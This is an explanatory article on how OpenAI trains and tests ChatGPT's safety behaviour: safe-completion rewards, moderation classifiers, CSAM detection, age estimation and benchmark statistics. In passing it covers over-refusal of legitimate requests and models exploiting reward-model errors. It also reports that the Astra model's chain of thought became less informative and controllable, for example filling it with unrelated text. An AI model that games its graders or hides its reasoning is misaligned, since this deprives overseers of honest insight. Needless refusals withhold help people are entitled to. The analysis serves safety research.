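Deliberative alignment improved how models applied the policy, but for most subjects the policy still required them either to comply or to refuse. The exceptions were sensitive areas such as self-harm and medical advice, where OpenAI already used the term "safe completion". The choice between complying and refusing often depended on what the user seemed to want.

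In their paper on safe-completions, Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same technical values, but the first reads like an engineering exercise and the second sounds slightly more sinister. OpenAI's o3 model, which had undergone refusal training, answered the first in full, with calculations and recommended components, but refused the second outright.

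The information was equally useful to a bomb-maker with either wording of the question. Refusing the more suspicious wording protected nobody if the other wording produced the answer, and it may have turned away someone who had a legitimate purpose but wrote bluntly. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that a person asking such a question might be preparing a 4 July display, doing a school project or building explosives.

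When GPT-5 received the engineering version, it declined to give the values and explained why. It recommended consulting fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data and working under a licensed pyrotechnician, and it offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. A professional would find this less convenient than o3's full answer, but could get the missing values from the manufacturer.

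### Three kinds of answer and one reward

Safe-completion training keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model writes examples with access to the policy and OpenAI then removes the policy from them. But the instructions now give the model three ways to respond. It can answer directly if the request is harmless. If the subject is restricted but not completely banned, it can give general information and leave out operational detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative.

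In one training example from the paper, a user asks whether they can pay for chewing gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. In its chain of thought, the model classifies this as a request for help with theft, which the policy disallows, and plans a reply that mentions the consequences. In the reply, it declines, explains that concealing goods and leaving without paying is illegal in most places, and recommends saving up for the earbuds.

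That answer would have broken the 2024 style guidelines. It also mentions the "obvious ethical issues", which comes close to the lecturing that OpenAI had tried to discourage with rule-based rewards. Fine-tuning on model-written examples carries this risk because the new model learns the old one's manner as well as its judgement.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models read the user's prompt and the final answer, and each gives a score between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the answer complies fully with the policy and 0 if the violation is severe or definite, with intermediate values for borderline or minor violations. For requests about crime, the policy asks whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate harm. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it serves the user's underlying goals in another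 way, such as a clear explanation with safe alternatives. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose the reward models gave these invented scores to four answers to the fireworks question.

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the technical values | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards, where to find reliable data, and an offer of a checklist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
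| A fuller explanation with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A response that gives partial help without violating the policy receives the highest reward. A bare refusal scores only slightly higher than a dangerous answer, so a model that always refuses misses most of the available reward.

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a safety score of zero. If it added them instead, the four answers would earn 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4. The dangerous answer would then score almost as high as the bare refusal, and a small scoring error could reverse their order.

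Rewarding a safe alternative well also reduces the model's incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the safety model sometimes fails to detect the violation in the dangerous answer and gives that answer a score of 1. With the numbers above, the dangerous answer would earn more on average than a bare refusal if the safety model missed the violation more than 10% of the time, but to earn more than the partial help, the violation would have to be missed more than 60% of the time.

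The intermediate safety scores are a weak point. If the safety model scored the borderline answer 0.7 instead of 0.5, that answer's reward would rise to 0.63, and training would favour it over the fully safe answer. The method therefore depends on accurately scoring how severe small violations are, which is harder than spotting obvious ones.

### How safe-completions performed in OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a training set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and the two models differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had released both, so they better represent what users got, but they also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

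The test used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had anonymised. Of the prompts, 67% concerned illicit behaviour, 9% erotic content, and the rest hate or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer was safe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

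GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, which is the better test of the method, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it roughly unchanged on the others. This is consistent with the theory that judging outputs helps most when intent is unclear.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised the average helpfulness rating on malicious prompts by more than a point. But the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest rating, while a refusal that adds safety advice can earn a 2 and one with useful alternatives a 3. Much of the gain could therefore come from more informative refusals. These may well be an improvement, but the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that malicious users got more of what they wanted.

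#### The human study

To check the automatic grades, the researchers asked people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all related to illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. They did not see OpenAI's policy and judged for themselves what was safe.

| Models compared | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
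|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Reviewers called the remaining comparisons ties. They also tended to prefer the safe-completion models' answers when asked which better balanced helpfulness and avoiding harm.

The human results make it less likely that the new models merely learned to satisfy OpenAI's graders. The training method appears to explain only part of GPT-5's advantage, because the average on the reviewers' safety scale from 0 to 3 rose by 0.13 between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking but by only 0.06 in the controlled pair. GPT-5's other improvements could account for the difference, or, as the researchers suggest, a more capable model may learn safe-completion better.

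#### The mistakes that remain

Safe-completion models still gave unsafe answers, but these tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had a harm rating of moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the human study, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with safe-completion training in the controlled pair and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

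The reward explains fairly well why a safe-completion model's errors are less serious. Refusal training gives the model two main options, complying or refusing, so if it wrongly complies, it may provide everything the user asked for. When it helps a user, a safe-completion model still earns more reward by leaving out dangerous detail, so its errors are more likely to be one sentence it should have left out than a complete set of instructions.

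The controlled experiment also found that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and consider the additional failures likely to be less severe. A plausible cause is that a model that adds useful information to a refusal has more chances to disclose too much. Outright refusal may therefore still be safer for openly criminal requests, so the case for safe-completions rests mainly on ambiguous requests and on less severe mistakes.

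The new method also did not improve the released product's handling of some kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o with the faster GPT-5 model that answered most ChatGPT questions. The new model did significantly better on violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual outputs by hand and judged the violations low in severity.

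#### OpenAI's policy, prompts and graders

OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the prompts and built the automatic graders. A model trained to score well with one grader that applies the policy will tend to score well with another that applies the same policy. If the policy is too lenient about some kind of fraud, for example, neither the training nor the automatic test will reveal the problem.

The human study only partly answers this objection. It covered only illicit behaviour, so it doesn't show how people would rate the models' handling of erotica or hate. A reviewer without specialist knowledge may also struggle to tell whether a technical paragraph would help someone attack a computer network. Independent researchers can test the released models on their own prompts, but they can't repeat the experiment on private ChatGPT conversations.

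The objection applies less to the severity results, because the grader that rated harm did not receive OpenAI's policy. But the grader was still a language model, estimating how likely an answer was to cause real-world harm, which is difficult even for experts.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has published no comparable account of how it trained its 2026 models to handle disallowed content. The GPT-5 card contains a short passage about reasoning models learning to follow OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI repeated it almost word for word for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for Astra in September. Readers can't tell from these passages whether the company still uses the same reward formula.

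OpenAI still uses the term "safe-completion" for the behaviour it wants. In the Astra card, it calls its main measure on difficult prompts the "safe completion rate". This measure checks only that the model's responses and actions are not disallowed. A bare refusal would presumably pass, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave useful partial answers.

The card does describe several changes to training:

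- OpenAI built new safety training for users under 18 into Astra's post-training, and also taught the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with them. OpenAI had published its first dedicated tests for this age group only the month before, with an update to GPT-5.6.
- Training included attacks written by other models. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had produced no training data, to see whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks.
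- Astra studied the Model Spec by working through a large and varied set of examples that apply its principles to realistic situations. OpenAI hopes that this develops judgement that carries over to new cases.

Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people can ask the same question and receive different answers. This departs somewhat from the idea of judging only the output, but it may be a reasonable exception because a user's history can reveal intent more reliably than the wording of one request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions changes to grading during reinforcement learning, but it discusses them in connection with Astra's alignment generally and gives no details.

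Guan and colleagues hoped deliberative alignment would train models to be "right for the right reasons", and one of its original attractions was that the chain of thought seemed to show whether they were. More capable models may have weakened this advantage. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was often shorter and less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote there. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

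In one test, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. OpenAI ran these tests on academic questions, not requests for disallowed content, but they suggest that citing the right policy in the chain of thought is now weaker evidence that the policy determined the answer than it was in 2024. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by directly rewarding the chain of thought, and is still investigating what did.

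## Classifiers that check requests and answers

Because training can't guarantee a refusal, OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate from the chat model, to check conversations. OpenAI says these classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

These classifiers are the most literal use of supervised learning in ChatGPT's guardrails, because they learn directly from examples that people have labeled.

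### From a definition to a trained classifier

A few months before ChatGPT's launch, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described the classifier behind the company's Moderation API in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*.

The team first defined labels for five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It added separate labels for three serious subcategories: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. The instructions also had to cover what doesn't count. For example, a passage from a sex education leaflet mentions sex but isn't meant to arouse anyone, so labellers should not mark it as sexual content. If two labellers interpret such a rule differently, the classifier learns a mixture of both interpretations.

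Examples of disallowed content are also hard to find. If one message in 1,000 is disallowed, labelling 10,000 random messages turns up only about ten. The researchers used active learning, in which an early version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. It scores a large batch of unlabelled text, and people label the passages with high scores and those it is least certain about. The team then retrains the classifier and repeats the process. Some of the sample still has to be random, because the classifier can't select kinds of abuse that it scores near zero.

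The researchers also had a language model write examples for categories where real ones were scarce. Artificial examples can correct bias too. If most training sentences that name a religious group are hateful, the classifier may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. Adding harmless sentences about the group counters this.

For the classifier itself, the team took a small pre-trained language model and replaced its final layer with eight outputs, one per label. For each label, training typically minimises a loss of the form

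$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 if a person applied the label and 0 if not. Suppose the classifier gives a threatening message a score of 0.20 for violence. If the labeller marked it as violent, the loss is $-\log 0.20 = 1.61$, and training raises the score considerably. If the labeller marked it as harmless, the loss is only 0.22.

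A wrong label pushes the score in the wrong direction, so the researchers audited the labels. They also trained classifiers on one part of the data and tested them on the rest. When a classifier's prediction differed greatly from a label, a person could check whether the labeller had made a mistake.

None of the eight labels covered advice on committing crimes. In September 2024, OpenAI rebuilt the Moderation API on GPT-4o and added two text categories for such advice, one for illicit behaviour in general and one for violent illicit behaviour. The new version could also assess images. Before then, a request for shoplifting tips didn't fit any category in the public tool, so ChatGPT's response probably depended mostly on how OpenAI had trained the chat model.

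### The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text

People have to read the disallowed examples to label them. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled them. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

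Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and reviewed internal documents, including payslips. OpenAI's contracts with Sama, signed in late 2021, were worth about $200,000 and set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and said the $12.50 also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and benefits.

Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. At 200 passages a shift, a worker would have had less than three minutes for each, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long.

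All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality in front of a child. The workers described their counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, and one said Sama had repeatedly refused his requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that workers could have individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said that classifying harmful material was a necessary step towards detecting it and keeping it out of training data.

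Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project collecting images for OpenAI. It had delivered 1,400 images, and according to its own records, a few showed child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never asked for such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication.

Four interviews can't establish how most of the three dozen or so workers fared. But the payslips support the account of low pay, and even by Sama's figures, the workers received less than a third of the hourly rate OpenAI paid. The contracts covered only part of the labelling for OpenAI's classifiers, and they don't show what conditions OpenAI's labellers work under now.

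### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier gives each message a score, and OpenAI has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a message. When disallowed messages are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages break the rules. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 disallowed messages and 9,990 harmless ones (1% of 999,000). The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

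$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.7\%.$$

More than nine in ten flagged messages are harmless, although the classifier is right about 99% of the time. This is the base-rate problem. Harmless messages outnumber violations 999 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces more flags than a high success rate on the violations. If 10,000 of the messages broke the rules instead of 1,000, 49% of the messages flagged by the same classifier would be violations.

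Raising the threshold removes many false flags but makes the classifier miss more violations. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches. The table continues the example with 1,000 violations and invented error rates.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Medium | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| High | 600 | 100 | 86% |

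The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Let $p$ be the probability that a message breaks the rules, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a violation and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting against a harmless message. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

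The system should act when the probability of a violation exceeds 0.1 if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false flag, or 0.9 if the reverse is true. Sending a message for a second automatic check does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. Closing an account can make someone lose years of conversations, which justifies a much higher threshold, ideally with human review. The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 90% of the messages scored 0.9 are violations.

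An output filter can also compensate for a weakness in the chat model. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed an additional safeguard against graphic erotic content that is meant to do this. OpenAI calls it a system-level mitigation, which suggests a classifier that reads the answer. Adding or adjusting such a filter is quicker than putting the chat model through another round of training, and OpenAI could relax the filter for verified adults if it ever launched adult mode. But the base-rate problem applies here too. Novelists and people asking about sexual health write far more borderline text than the average user, so they probably see most of the filter's mistakes.

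### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns its policy from the labels. When the policy changes, the old labels become outdated, as ratings do, and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classification models that anyone can download. A moderator gives the model a written policy with each piece of text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The moderator can change how the model labels text by editing the policy. For example, the model should flag a homeowner's question about how burglars choose houses if the policy bans all discussion of burglary methods, but allow the question if the policy bans only instructions a burglar could act on.

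OpenAI based these models on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies and spends more computing power on applying them. This is easier when it can change a policy without retraining.

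OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these classifiers with general-purpose models. One test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched. The other two tests used ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, and the dataset that Markov and colleagues released in 2022. For those two tests, the table shows the F1 score, which is calculated from precision and recall.

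| Model | All labels correct | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Scores in the first column are low partly because the model must apply every policy correctly to get a case right. A model that applied each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time ($0.9^7$). Still, even OpenAI's best tool mislabelled something in almost half of the test cases. The extra training helped most on this test, raising the larger model's score by nearly 14 percentage points.

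OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy supplied by the moderator. OpenAI recommends considering a trained classifier for more complex risks. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes is also limited as an explanation, since it can include rules that aren't in the policy.

#### Fast checks before slow ones

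Safety Reasoner is too slow and expensive to run on everything because it reasons before every label, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content to send to it.

This arrangement also reduces the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, the fast classifier flagged 950 violations and 9,990 harmless messages. Suppose a slower model then confirms 90% of the violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless messages. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so precision rises from 8.7% to 63%, while the slow model processes only about 1% of the traffic. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because messages that the first classifier gets wrong tend to be hard for the second one too. The slow model also can't catch the 50 violations that the fast one missed.

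In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in parallel with the conversation so users don't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe, but the user may already have read part of the answer.

#### Reading the chat model's internal activity

Another way to make checks cheaper is to use calculations that the chat model has already done. While a model processes text, it represents each position as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers instead of on the words. In its simplest form, it computes

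$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ contains one learned weight for each of them, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. People still have to label example conversations as harmful or harmless to train it. But running the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of the answer, and it can update its score with every token.

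Anthropic described such a system for its own chatbot in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Classifiers that need little computing power, including probes, screen all conversations and pass suspicious ones to classifiers that need more. The complete system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the company's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

A probe only works with the model it was trained on, so a company that replaces its chat model every few months has to retrain its probes just as often, but it can keep using an ordinary text classifier.

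### Detecting child sexual abuse material

Sexual images of children are illegal in nearly every country that OpenAI serves, and the company can't send such images to ordinary contractors for labelling. It uses two methods to detect them.

The older method is hash matching, the fingerprint comparison that OpenAI also uses to filter training data. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends tools such as Meta's PDQ. PDQ is a perceptual hash, so resizing or slightly altering an image changes only a small part of its fingerprint. False matches are rare, but hash matching can't identify a new photograph or generated image, because nobody has recorded its fingerprint.

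Classifiers check uncatalogued images for visual signs of abuse. ChatGPT has used one from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. OpenAI has found that some users upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them in detail, so the checks have to cover uploads as well as requests.

OpenAI made 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier, according to Assodigitale's *OpenAI aumento segnalazioni sfruttamento minorile 2024*. The number of reported items rose by a much smaller factor, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the earlier reports averaged more than three items each and the later ones about one. These figures don't show how much abuse itself increased, since more users, more ways to upload images and better detection could all have contributed to the rise.

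#### The classifier of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own image classifier, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier includes a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. Vetted organisations can use it for free, but they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a launch partner that makes free safety software.

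Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of flagged images that show abuse would rise from 10% to about 19%. This matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would have to look at 420 harmless images instead of 900, but the system would miss about as many abusive images as before.

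*OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express) attributes the 48% figure to tests with partners. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* and Newsroom America both attribute it to OpenAI's own evaluation, so it isn't an independent result.

Three companies that tested the classifier early also reported figures, but each measured something different. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is the classifier's precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's rules for bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is its recall for one type of image.

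OpenAI (2026) also published a model card describing the classifier's training data, performance and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed this in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because other developers of such classifiers don't publish one. NCMEC had given OpenAI access to controlled data from past cases to train and test the classifier.

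According to the card, the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed about 39% of the images of Black children, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, and expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

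This problem could easily be missed in the overall 48% figure, since an average mostly reflects the largest groups in the data. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed images, but it would also send reviewers more harmless ones. If the cause is too few examples, better training data would be a more complete solution.

#### Warnings and suspensions

OpenAI introduced new penalties on the same day. When the system flags an attempt to find or generate sexual material involving children, ChatGPT warns the user that such material causes harm even when the images are AI-generated, and directs them to specialist support. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though the support information remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure and reports to the authorities.

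OpenAI developed the approach of using a short suspension with organisations that work to prevent abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The reasoning appears to be that some people will stop or seek help if someone confronts them early, while an immediate ban could send them to a service with weaker safeguards. OpenAI hasn't reported how many people stop after a warning, so the benefit is still unproven.

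The gradual penalties also limit the damage from false flags. A survivor who describes their own abuse uses many of the same words as an offender, and could be deeply upset by a warning and a deleted conversation. Kumari reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when users disclose abuse.

### Estimating a user's age

To apply its stricter rules for users under 18, OpenAI has to identify them. Asking for a date of birth isn't enough, because a 14-year-old can enter a false one.

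Age prediction is a classifier that assesses an account instead of a message. According to OpenAI, it uses signals such as how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. Each signal is weak evidence of age, so the model combines many of them into one estimate. Adults whom the system places in the under-18 version can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company.

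In early 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would be foolproof. The 12% figure comes from an unspecified stage of development, so it may not apply to the current system.

Suppose the system still classified 12% of minors as adults, and also classified 5% of adults as minors. Among 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors, it would correctly restrict 88,000 minors and leave 12,000 with the adult version. It would also restrict 45,000 adults, who would make up about a third of everyone in the under-18 version. OpenAI could move the threshold to protect more of the 12,000 minors, but it would then have to ask more adults for a selfie or a document.

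OpenAI uses the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age, which amounts to a low threshold for classifying someone as a minor. This is reasonable while the adult version still restricts erotica, because a wrongly restricted adult loses relatively little and can appeal with proof of age. OpenAI can also find this error more easily than the opposite one, because wrongly restricted adults complain, while a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has little reason to report it.

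## Test results on difficult requests and on harmless ones

Classifiers can keep users from seeing a weakness in the chat model, so OpenAI tests the model's training with system-level safeguards switched off and counts the disallowed answers. The requests come from real use, whereas its jailbreak tests use purpose-built attacks. OpenAI also tests whether the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would never give a disallowed answer.

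### How the difficult tests work

OpenAI used to rely on a standard set of requests for disallowed content. By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's recent models handled the set almost perfectly, and the company planned to stop publishing the results. Researchers call a test saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to show whether a new model is better. Suppose one model gives two disallowed answers to a set of 500 requests and its successor gives one. The score rises from 0.996 to 0.998, but a difference of one answer could easily be luck.

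The replacement, called the Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built it around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. An automatic scoring program, or autograder, checks the tested model's reply to each conversation against OpenAI's policy. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing disallowed. It does not reflect severity, so a murder scene with one gratuitous sentence counts the same as several pages of gore.

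OpenAI ran the safety tests on the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings that ChatGPT offers, because the vast majority of use happens at those settings.

### What a score of 0.92 means

A score of 0.92 means the model gave a disallowed answer in 8 of every 100 difficult test conversations. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic, so they don't show that 8% of ChatGPT's ordinary answers are disallowed.

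Suppose 1,000 of every 1,000,000 conversations are as difficult as those in the test. At a score of 0.92, the model fails in 80 of them. If it also fails in one of every 100,000 other conversations, that adds about 10, for a total of about 90, or 0.009%. The system-level safeguards would stop some of these answers. The real rate depends mainly on how common difficult conversations are, which the score doesn't measure.

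Even a tiny failure rate can produce many disallowed answers. OpenAI claims more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. If each user had one conversation a week, the hypothetical rate of 0.009% would mean 108,000 disallowed answers a week before any filtering.

The way OpenAI chose the cases also affects comparisons between models. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the failures that put a conversation into the set happened by chance, and the same model might well pass on another attempt. Part of a later model's improvement over the models whose failures OpenAI collected therefore comes from the selection. Comparisons between two later models don't have this problem.

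One of OpenAI's difficult tests simulates long conversations with users at risk of self-harm. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two models released that month, scored 0.901 on this test, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced. When OpenAI tried Sol on real traffic, however, it saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the dangerous conversations may have been too rare to show up in a trial. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

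OpenAI has also started to examine more typical use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers representative prompts as well as difficult ones, and in July 2026 OpenAI added forecasts of how disallowed content would change once GPT-5.6 was in use. The blogger thezvi welcomed the shift towards real traffic. He cares little whether someone can get the model to say something hateful, as long as this is rare in practice.

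### Crime, gore and sexual content

The August card for GPT-5.6 compares the two new ChatGPT models, Sol and the smaller Luna, with earlier versions. Higher scores are better.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
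| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

Sol gave almost no disallowed help with nonviolent crime, but it produced disallowed gore in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines gore narrowly, as graphic or gratuitously gory content. Violent roleplay, violent thoughts and help with violence are counted separately, as violent illicit behaviour, where Sol scored 0.959. OpenAI used to call the gore category "violence" and renamed it to prevent confusion between the two categories.

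Thezvi doesn't object to gore when the user wants it. He treats the score as a warning sign because a company that can't control gore may have a wider problem with its training.

Comparing scores across categories is risky because OpenAI built each category's test set from a different collection of failures. The conversations about sex may be harder than those about fraud. The score for nonviolent crime also looks close to the maximum, which could mean that its test set has become too easy.

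The rules probably explain some of the pattern, since the model has to judge context far more for gore and erotica than for a question about forging a cheque. The rule on sexual content involving minors doesn't depend on context, so the model may instead have difficulty recognising that a character is a child when the user never gives an age.

#### Which changes could be chance

OpenAI found that Sol differed significantly from the June model only on gore and sexual content. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it tested such differences with an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. Let $b$ be the number that only the old model passed and $c$ the number that only the new one passed. If the models were equally good, each of these conversations would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

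$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

for unequal $b$ and $c$. If only the old model passed 12 conversations and only the new one passed 3, $p$ is 0.035, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. With 8 and 4, $p$ is 0.39, so the new model's lower score could easily be chance.

Some of the test sets appear to be small. OpenAI doesn't give their sizes beside the scores, but the extremism scores are all consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If the set is that size, Sol's fall from 0.943 to 0.906 means five bad answers instead of three. The nonviolent crime scores are consistent with a set of about 300, in which Sol would have failed once.

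A real decline can also go undetected when test sets are small, especially if OpenAI compares each model only with the one before it. On sexual content involving minors, a category where OpenAI allows no exceptions, the share of bad answers was 0.9% after the May update, 6.1% after the June update and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI's statement that Sol is comparable to its predecessor refers only to the rise from 6.1% to 7.8%, which is much smaller than the rise since May.

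#### Why the scores go up and down

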